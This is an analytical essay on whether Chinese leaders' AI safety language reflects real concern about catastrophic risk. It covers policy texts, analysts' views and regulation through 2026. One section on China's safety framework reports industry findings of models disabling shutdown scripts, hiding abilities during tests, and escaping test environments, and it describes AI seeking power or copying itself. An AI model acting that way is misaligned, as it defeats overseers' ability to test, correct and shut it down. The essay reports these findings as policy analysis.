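However, not all Chinese critics of fast AI development are concerned about safety. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes "accelerationist" advisers who see AI as a solution to the country's economic troubles, and sceptics who complain about lost jobs and wasted money as well as social and safety problems. An official may oppose subsidies for an unneeded data centre without having any view on loss of control.

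### What the development-first analysts say about safety

Few analysts appear to say outright that the documents' lines on safety are empty. Most of those who stress development mention those lines only briefly or not at all.

Paul Triolo read Xi's demand for chips as a response to what the leaders probably see as "an existential threat from falling behind on AI development". People who fear AI usually apply the word "existential" to the technology itself, but Triolo thought Xi had American power in mind. He ended his contribution to DigiChina's forum with "game on for AI supremacy" and did not discuss the sentence about unprecedented risks.

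Bishop skipped it too. His highlights in Sinocism were the paragraph on chips, which he called good news for the Chinese company Huawei, the one on spreading AI through the economy, and the last one, on cooperation with developing countries. He thought the last one was a smart response to an American draft rule that would have rationed computing power by country. But Bishop also left out the paragraph on taxes, procurement and education, and that doesn't imply he considers Chinese subsidies meaningless. He printed the full text below his highlights.

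*Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), by Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, reduces Xi's demands to five bullet points, the fourth being regulations and standards. The firm expected a wave of government support for AI and warned that overexcited local officials would back weak companies. It did not mention unprecedented risks, perhaps because it was mainly advising readers on where the money would go.

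Loke paid more attention to governance, the last of her three main points. She connected Xi's words about "beneficial, safe, and fair" AI with the Politburo's earlier call, made after the release of ChatGPT, to balance development with governance.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Stabilization and 'Struggle'* places the AI session in the context of a trade war. The Politburo had met on the same day to discuss the economy and described an "international economic and trade struggle". "Struggle" is a loaded Party word that can mean anything from mass mobilisation to hybrid war. The article presents AI as part of China's preparation for a long confrontation. It reports Xi's call for early warning and emergency response in a single sentence and does not suggest he was insincere.

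The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, comes close to arguing the opposite of the boilerplate claim. It treats the Third Plenum as Xi's attempt to speed up modernisation and does not mention the AI safety clause. But it argues that the Party's own controls are the biggest obstacle to its AI ambitions, and calls the Party's obsession with security "a straitjacket it chooses to wear". Limits on moving data abroad make AI harder to build, and the rule that chatbots must reflect socialist values makes it harder to export. A government that accepts these drawbacks means what it says about *anquan*. On this account, though, its main motive is to control information, which has little to do with preventing catastrophe.

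Helen Toner comes closest to claiming that the safety language is boilerplate, because she stressed how little Xi's message had changed, but she did not call the language empty. The claim is better understood as an impression readers may get from silence and brevity than as a position these analysts have defended.

### A worked example

A line about safety is stronger evidence that leaders are concerned if unconcerned leaders would rarely have issued it. The figures below are hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real ones.

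Suppose an analyst begins with a 30 percent chance that China's leaders are seriously concerned about catastrophic AI risk. The analyst thinks concerned leaders would issue a certain text 90 percent of the time, and unconcerned leaders 60 percent of the time. Out of 100 possible leaderships, 30 would be concerned, and 27 of them would issue the text. The other 70 would be unconcerned, and 42 of them would issue it too. Of the 69 leaderships that issue the text, 27 are concerned, so seeing the text raises the analyst's estimate by only nine points, to 39 percent.

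If unconcerned leaders would issue the text only 20 percent of the time, 14 of the 70 would do so, and 27 of the 41 leaders who issue it, or 66 percent, would be concerned. The table shows how the result changes when only the behaviour of unconcerned leaders differs.

| How often unconcerned leaders would issue the text | Chance that the leaders are concerned, given the text |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
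| 60% | 39% |
| 40% | 49% |
| 20% | 66% |

The first row is true boilerplate. Both kinds of leader are equally likely to issue the text, so the analyst learns nothing from it.

Leaders who are unconcerned about catastrophe may still be very anxious about rumours, hackers and stolen data, and those worries would lead them to publish lines about AI *anquan* quite often. Because the word is broad enough to cover these worries, its use is much weaker evidence for the endorsement reading.

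The phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" belongs near the top of the table. Xi used it in 2018 and again in 2025, and he would probably have used it in 2025 no matter what he feared about AI.

The 2024 clause is closer to the 60 percent case. The Chinese government already regulated algorithms and wanted a say in global rules, so it had several reasons to promise a supervision system. Xi's instruction to leave general measures out of the decision lowers the figure somewhat, because the drafters had to give up space for the clause.

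In his 2025 Politburo remarks, Xi said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges," but he also said it brings unprecedented opportunities. Leaders who worried only about deepfakes could have said the same, so the phrase doesn't show that Xi was concerned about more severe risks.

Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are harder to interpret. Xi's staff don't add such systems to every technology, since they left them out of the January 2026 readout on future industries. But the Jamestown Foundation article shows that the Politburo's economic meeting on the day of the AI session also called for emergency planning, in that case against trade shocks, so emergency language was in use that week for reasons unrelated to AI. A figure of about 40 percent seems reasonable and would leave the analyst close to even odds.

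One has to look beyond the two documents to find a text of the 20 percent kind. In July 2026 Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes. A leader who feared only rumours and hacking would have little reason to say that. In the same speech Xi repeated his 2025 demand for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time saying that its purposes included preventing malicious use and keeping AI under human control. He may already have had these purposes in mind in 2025, or he may have added them after fifteen months of rapid progress in AI.

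MIRI also quotes Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that AI should become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's box". This vivid language doesn't show that China's government is worried, because a government that wanted influence over international rules would send someone to Davos to say such things either way.

An analyst who repeated the calculation for every phrase in the 2025 readout would overstate the evidence, because the phrases share one speaker and one set of drafters. Two independent texts of the 20 percent kind would take the analyst from 30 percent to 90, but a second phrase from the same readout adds much less than the first.

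### "Fearmongering" and human control in September 2026

In September 2026 Beijing attacked an American appeal to slow AI down, and ten days later Xi told Donald Trump that AI must stay under human control. Each side in the dispute can cite one of these statements.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for both a slowdown and chip controls. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, and wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He asked all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development".

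Journalists disagreed about what Guo was rejecting. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, understood him to be rejecting calls for a slowdown. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, presented his words as a response to Amodei's demand for limits on Chinese AI. Guo did not mention slowing down in the remarks Xinhua quoted. "Fear-mongering" could mean spreading fear of AI or of China, and Amodei had done both.

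Analysts who think development comes first point to AI's importance to China's sovereignty. Lian Jye Su of Omdia, a technology research firm, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. In remarks to The Guardian, relayed by The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), he called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after years of narrowing the gap.

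Those who think Beijing is concerned about AI risk reply that it objected to the terms. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the same newspaper that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, which had published a new edition of its AI safety framework that week. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed out in the ABC News report that Washington wanted cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, and asked what that cooperation would look like.

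Chinese state media made a similar argument in harsher language. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and experts Qi interviewed for the newspaper said both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. But Global Times accepted that the risks were real. Chen Qingrui argued in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) that naming a winner would not make shared dangers disappear. State media could also discuss slower timetables. Seven months earlier, China Daily had printed Zeng Yi's case for caution in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the words "Better slow than sorry", although the editors added that his views were not necessarily theirs.

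Officials in Beijing may also be calm because they trust the power of the state. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), by Lily Kuo, suggests that Beijing's answer to a rogue AI might be to pull the plug, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible. Leaders who believed this would work could treat loss of control as a serious police matter without fearing extinction. They might be wrong, though, as Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told The Guardian that neither government seemed ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

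A fairer US offer would help show which explanation is right. If Washington proposed equal limits for both countries and dropped its chip controls, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to accept if they feared catastrophe, but much less if they mainly wanted to catch up. Trump was not making such an offer. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that hours before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

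In the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of their talks, Xi said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that "AI must be kept under human control". According to the summary, Trump said that "AI concerns the future of humanity". This is close to a line in Xi's own 2023 initiative, and it is odd coming from Trump, who had called fears of AI a hoax earlier that month. Chinese officials probably put whatever Trump said into their own vocabulary, though the summary may still be accurate about the general subject. The White House had not published its version by the next morning, so nobody could compare the two.

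Xi's demand for human control contradicts the foreign ministry's earlier statement only if keeping control requires slower development. Amodei thinks it does, but Gao disagrees and would restrict certain systems while letting the rest of the field move at full speed. If Xi agrees with Gao, he can sincerely support both statements. Human control is also an easy principle for Xi to support, since he attached no limits on Chinese companies to it.

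The visit produced an agreement between the two governments to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said afterwards that the countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and avoid an arms race. His call for brakes contrasts with his ministry's recent complaint about fearmongering, but he wanted both countries to install them, and in the same interview he urged Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI.

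On 19 November, Trump again rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump was likely to refuse anything binding, so Xi took little risk by offering cooperation, and the offer is weaker evidence of Xi's views than it would be if Trump had been ready to accept.

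### Why China hawks seldom cite the texts

Few named China hawks cite either document, even though the development-first reading would help their case. They usually argue from what China can build and its incentive to cheat, so they don't need to know what Xi believes. Xi also calls the risks of AI unprecedented in his Politburo remarks, which makes the remarks awkward evidence for anyone who argues that China does not care about those risks.

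In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer, his letter was about China's growing capabilities and the danger of falling behind. He wrote it before the Politburo readout existed, and his argument did not depend on the plenum. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, does make a claim about beliefs, writing that the Party's leaders saw the future as something to seize, not to fear. But his evidence is from 2017, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go.

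The clearest exception is Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, who describes the pursuit of AGI as a contest between political systems. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he uses the 2025 readout as a central piece of evidence. China's 2017 AI plan had defined "new-generation" AI to include general-purpose models, and Xi used the term "new-generation" in April 2025 when he told the Politburo to win the advantage in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Johnson concludes that Xi's speech was "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon".

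Johnson does not mention the unprecedented risks. He interprets "safe, reliable, and controllable" to mean that the Party will shape advanced AI to suit its internal security and its military. This gives the safety language a sinister meaning, but still treats it as a real guide to policy.

Johnson's argument is also weakened because Xi did not mention AGI, just as he did not mention loss of control, and Johnson has to take the idea of AGI from older documents. Loke read the same speech as a choice of adoption over AGI. If Johnson is right, however, his conclusion supports the endorsement reading more than he acknowledges, because a leader who expects to build machines as capable as people has more reason to worry about controlling them.

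## What China did after the two documents

Johnson and Loke drew opposite conclusions about AGI from a speech in which Xi never mentioned it, and a closer reading is unlikely to show which of them was right. But several analysts also predicted what China would do next, and by December 2026 enough had happened to check their predictions.

### What the analysts expected

After the plenum, The Economist thought new limits on AI research were possible. Sheehan made no firm forecast but suggested watching whether China gave more power to institutions working on the safety of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. An even stronger signal would be a national body like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023 to test such models for dangerous abilities. Rumours of a Chinese institute circulated throughout 2024, but several parts of the government wanted to lead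 on AI, and Sheehan expected them to struggle to agree.

The China Media Project interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024) described the plenum clause as a matter of public safety. Asked about a national AI law, the interviewee said the text would most likely not appear for another two years, "maybe more".

After the Politburo session of April 2025, Scott Singer wrote in DigiChina's forum that Xi's instructions "signal imminent regulatory action". Wagner and Zhou thought it unclear whether the speech would speed anything up, because China's standards bodies already had detailed work plans. Their colleagues at Concordia AI were slightly more hopeful, writing in *AI Safety in China* that the speech might mean faster work on standards or regulations.

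A forecast of "regulatory action" is easy to meet if every official document counts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of 2024 sorts Chinese AI governance into layers that include national guidance, regulations, research ethics, voluntary standards and local measures. Companies can be punished for breaking regulations but usually not for ignoring voluntary standards. A rule's subject also matters, because a strict rule against political rumours is not evidence that anyone in Beijing fears losing control of AI.

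### Three versions of a safety framework

The first detailed follow-up to the plenum was the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. The Cyberspace Administration's standards committee, TC260, wrote it to tell the industry which risks the authorities cared about and how to reduce them. China Media Project described it as a roadmap, "or even a wishlist", without the force of law.

Most of the risks were familiar, such as false answers, discrimination and crime. The last was that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and then compete with humans for control. The committee said only that it could not rule this out.

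The committee expanded the scenario in September 2025. Version 2.0 described a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, after which AI might gather resources and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The committee also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website said was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

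Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, and by then the committee no longer treated the subject as purely hypothetical. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what they can foresee and control. The framework also calls for work on agreed norms for AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), so an official Chinese committee explicitly names the category of risk at the center of the dispute.

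The same document also supports the development-first reading. The drafters call innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), although they also say that development and safety deserve equal weight. They want regulators to tolerate experiments and use "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can try new products and make mistakes. They also count foreign export controls among the safety risks, much as the security minister did in his essay that week.

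The framework has not led to the limits on research that The Economist considered possible. It is voluntary, so it cannot impose them, and the drafters asked regulators to be lenient towards research. Their only proposal on catastrophic risks was to study what the norms should be.

The framework may still have some force. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 was guidance, not compulsory law, but that regulators could measure companies against it. A Chinese developer that depends on the Cyberspace Administration's goodwill has good reason to read it. It is unknown how often officials have used it this way, particularly for loss of control.

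### The emergency plan of February 2025

Wagner and Zhou identified the revised National Emergency Response Plan as one of the precedents for Xi's emergency systems. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* treated the plan as part of a wider trend of national security and emergency planners taking up AI safety.

On 28 February, the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. According to the newsletter, the session covered AI risks under public security, together with disaster prevention, workplace safety, and food and drugs. The Central Committee had grouped AI with nearly the same topics in July 2024. The repetition strengthens Sheehan's argument from placement by making it less likely that the drafters of the 2024 decision put the AI clause there only because they had no better place for it.

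An emergency plan sets out whom officials must call and what they must do when something goes wrong. It does not require AI companies to test their models or refrain from building them, so a country can have such a plan and still build AI as fast as possible. Still, including AI in the plan shows that officials expected some of its dangers to arrive suddenly, which is not how they usually talk about biased algorithms or lost jobs.

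### China's counterpart to a safety institute

In February 2025, CnAISDA's founders launched the association alongside the AI summit in Paris as China's version of a safety institute. This was the sign Sheehan had named less than six months earlier. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account and draws on interviews with dozens of people.

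Singer and colleagues found a coalition of existing bodies rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research organisations linked to the industry ministry. One of those two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little connection to AI safety. They suspected it was there to provide administrative support or represent industry.

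Most of the people behind CnAISDA, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, had warned about extreme risks for years. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote an article about the launch and seemed closely connected to the association, though its website did not mention her. The association's telephone number and address were at Tsinghua.

CnAISDA's main task was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test models itself. Several members did run tests, including tests of whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work was sometimes unclear. CnAISDA's leaders said they had the government's support. Singer and colleagues believed them but could not establish its exact relationship with the government.

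The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, reverses the order and calls the body a research network. Foreign institutes would naturally notice that safety comes first in the English name, and Chinese ministries would see that the association had not put it ahead of growth.

So CnAISDA was only partly the sign Sheehan had been looking for. He had written that an institute's mission, leadership and powers would reveal the government's priorities. CnAISDA's leaders shared Western advocates' concern about catastrophe, but it had little power. Singer and colleagues concluded that Beijing probably backed it mainly to get a place in international discussions. In July 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) described how China tests its models, crediting the regulators without mentioning CnAISDA.

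### The rules that bind companies

Sheehan calls China's binding rules on AI the most detailed in the world, and says regulators have built up a system of compulsory registration and testing of models without dramatically slowing innovation. According to Singer and Sheehan, the number of generative AI services filed with the Cyberspace Administration rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

This system began as a way to control information. Sheehan told Colville that even after the government relaxed its rules in 2023, officials were constantly testing models and changing their definition of unacceptable content from week to week. He also expected selective enforcement, with regulators who "throw a lot down on paper" and punish companies when it suits them. In practice, binding rules may therefore matter less than their wording suggests, and voluntary rules may matter more.

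Regulators published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content in September 2024 and adopted them in March 2025. The rules took effect that September, four months after Xi's speech, but the speech cannot explain them because regulators had adopted them before he gave it. Providers must add visible labels as well as hidden ones in a file's metadata. The rules deal with deception and rumours, and have almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks.

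The Cybersecurity Law comes closer to the plenum's language. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. It commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and *anquan jianguan* (safety supervision), the same term the Central Committee had used fifteen months earlier. This gave the plenum's promise a basis in national law. But the article is about as vague as the plenum's clause, because it sets tasks for the state without specifying which tests a developer must run or which risks the state should monitor.

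By 2026, regulators had begun to use their older tools for other purposes, including strict rules for companion chatbots. The measure that came closest to addressing loss of control was issued in May, when the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies released guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines say developers should be able to detect improper behaviour by an agent, step in, block it and recover from it. They also say users should keep the final decision, and they list "operational loss of control" among the risks. That term would cover an agent that deletes a company's files, and might cover one that copies itself to other computers.

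| Measure | Legal force | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | Nearly all, including loss of control |
| Emergency plan, February 2025 | Directs officials | Sudden accidents and crises |
| Labelling rules, March 2025 | Binding on companies | Deceptive content |
| Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Binding, with tasks for the state | Unspecified |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Regulators' guidelines | Hijacked or uncontrolled agents |

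The stricter measures mostly cover content, while those that cover catastrophic risks are mostly voluntary. Companies seem to have followed the same priorities. In April 2025 Alibaba published an unusually open account of its safety work, and AI Safety in China found that the account was mostly about complying with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks. Alibaba's practice may have changed since, because the account predates the later versions of the framework and the guidelines on agents.

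### The AI law that did not arrive

A national AI law would have been the most obvious way to carry out the Central Committee's promise. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan, weeks after Xi told the Politburo to speed up work on laws and regulations.

Scholars kept working on their own proposals. In March 2025 a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the third version of a model law. It proposed licences for high-risk uses of AI and protection for employees who report serious dangers. The model law had no official status, though foreign readers sometimes mistake such texts for government drafts.

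In spring 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, said that China would speed up research on AI legislation that year, and a foreign ministry official repeated this at the United Nations in August. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin noted that China still had no such law.

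Three days later the legislature's standing committee finished a session that, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), produced new laws on corruption and Antarctica, a revised water law and amendments to fifteen others. The committee also ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, so China's legislature approved an international AI body before it passed a domestic AI law.

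Sheehan's forecast about the law was therefore correct, since more than two years had passed without one. Singer's forecast of "imminent regulatory action" was less accurate. Within nine months of the speech, China had a new version of the framework, labelling rules in force and an amended Cybersecurity Law. But regulators had adopted the labelling rules before he wrote, the framework was voluntary, and the new article in the Cybersecurity Law placed no specific requirements on developers. If he meant binding rules on the powerful models he mentioned in the same passage, none followed.

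Wagner and Zhou's doubts look better founded. The framework's three versions appeared a year apart, in September 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. There is no sign that the April 2025 speech made the standards committee work faster, though it may have changed what the committee wrote.

### Growth with numbers attached

The government was more precise about growth. In August 2025 the State Council published its plan for "AI+", a campaign to use AI throughout the economy and public services. It set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

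A month before the August plan, Singer and Sheehan had described AI+ as "more like a policy meme" than a plan, because it gave officials a slogan without dividing up the work. Local governments had already started to compete. Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, wanted an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The August plan added national targets against which Beijing could judge local officials. After the April session, Trivium had predicted a wave of government support for AI, and that prediction came true sooner than any about safety.

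China announced no comparable target for safety, such as the share of frontier models that should pass a test for dangerous abilities by 2027. Chinese officials work hard to meet numerical targets because their careers can depend on them, so this difference is better evidence for the development-first reading than the number of words in a speech. The evidence isn't decisive, since adoption is much easier to count than safety, and Western governments rarely set numerical goals for AI safety either.

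The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, combines the two aims. In its proposals for the plan, adopted in October 2025, the Central Committee called for AI+ to be carried out in full, and then for better laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical criteria. Xi had listed the same four items in the same order in April. The proposals also include AI, along with data, biology, space and the deep sea, among the newer fields in which China should build up its national security capacity. Chen Yixin's 2026 essay, which ranked political security first among AI's risks, shows how one minister understood that task.

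These documents still do not show what Beijing would do if safety and growth conflicted. The two clearly conflicted in 2023, before either of the disputed texts appeared. The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules for generative AI required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars objected in public, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version three months later was much milder. The Party gave way even though the rules were mainly about content, which it cares about a great deal. That suggests a costly rule against a more speculative danger would also face strong resistance.

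### How much the two texts caused

The plenum and Xi's speech did not necessarily cause the measures that followed them. The plan for CnAISDA, for example, was already under discussion before the plenum. Chinese experts had spoken in favour of a safety institute at a conference in Beijing in June 2024, a month earlier, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. According to Singer and colleagues, some people took the plenum clause as a sign that the leadership might support frontier safety. The clause may have helped those who wanted an institute.

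The connection is stronger for the first framework. On 12 August 2024, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration, gave an interview about carrying out the plenum decision. According to *AI Safety in China #17*, he said that China would maintain a minimum level of AI *anquan* by developing standards. A committee under his agency published the framework the next month. But a document of that length takes time to write, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of version 3.0, says that the first two versions carried out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and does not mention the plenum.

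Chinese officials also quote the leader whatever the policy, so their own explanations are unreliable. In the 2026 framework, the passage on loss of control includes the monitoring, early warning and emergency response measures that Xi mentioned in his April 2025 speech. The preface adds a line about strengthening risk awareness from his July 2026 speech in Shanghai. The committee might have written the same rules without either speech and added the quotations afterwards.

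In at least one case, Xi seems to have adopted language that a lower-level body used first. The committee described AI competing with humans for control in 2024 and made preventing loss of control a principle in 2025. Xi is not known to have used the phrase "loss of control" specifically about AI until July 2026, according to a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. The contributor also took Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks as a hint that he might be worried about flaws in how models are designed.

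Those two terms, *neisheng* and *yansheng*, also name two of the framework's three groups of risk. Ten months before Xi's speech, Wen told state television that the second version had extended the framework to *yansheng* risks, so Xi's drafters may simply have been following the committee. In version 3.0, the *yansheng* group ranges from effects on society and ethics to AI that escapes human control. Xi's phrase could therefore refer to lost jobs, loss of control over AI, or both.

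If the experts' language reached Xi in this way, the 2024 and 2025 texts fit better with a leadership that gradually accepted its specialists' description of the problem than with a worried leader giving orders. The same DigiChina contributor was unsure that the leadership had accepted even that description, and wrote that neither the July speech nor other policy signals clearly showed concern about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

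### The cycle of confidence and control

Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control over AI when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind or need growth. This explanation of the timing does not depend on what Xi fears. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How China saw its position | Policy |
|---|---|---|
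| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up, with steady growth | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong in AI, economy rebounding | Crackdown on technology companies, first AI rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, economy weak | Softer rules, AI law delayed |
| From early 2025 | Strong again after DeepSeek, economy weak | Uncertain |

The account explains well what happened to the AI law. Support for a comprehensive law grew in the second period, when Chinese companies dominated facial recognition and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. By mid-2023, more than a fifth of young people in the labour market were unemployed, ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese companies were, and the government put the law off. The delay can be explained without either the endorsement reading or the development-first reading.

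This account fits the 2024 clause less well. The Central Committee promised a new supervision system in the third period, when by this account it should have been loosening control. The promise required no sacrifice at the time, so the mismatch is small, but it suggests that concern about AI safety was growing for separate reasons.

Singer and Sheehan's account gives no clear prediction for the period after DeepSeek, when China was confident in its technology but its economy was weak. They accept that this makes Beijing's next moves harder to anticipate, and consider it the first time since 2017 that confidence and the economy had diverged. But their own first period doesn't quite fit that claim, because the economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year while China still saw itself as behind in AI. Regulation stayed light in that period, which suggests that technological confidence matters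 more than growth. If so, control should have tightened after early 2025.

China did tighten its controls on AI, but mostly to protect information and secrets. Besides the labelling rules, officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees had to hand in their passports. Treating AI researchers as holders of state secrets shows that the government considers AI an asset to guard, but doesn't show whether it thinks AI might become uncontrollable.

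The framework covered loss of control in more detail with each version, first while China felt behind and then after its confidence had returned, so the official treatment of this risk did not follow the cycle. The technology, however, changed steadily over those two years. Wen explained the 2026 revision by citing agents, which had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and the guidelines on agents came out a few months after the craze for "lobsters".

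That matches how Sheehan says Chinese regulators work. They write a narrow rule for a problem they can already see, then revise the rule when the technology changes. They issued their deepfake regulation five days before ChatGPT appeared and had to start again within months. With this approach, China will probably regulate runaway agents after some have caused trouble, as it began to do in 2026, but it is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe that gives no earlier warning.
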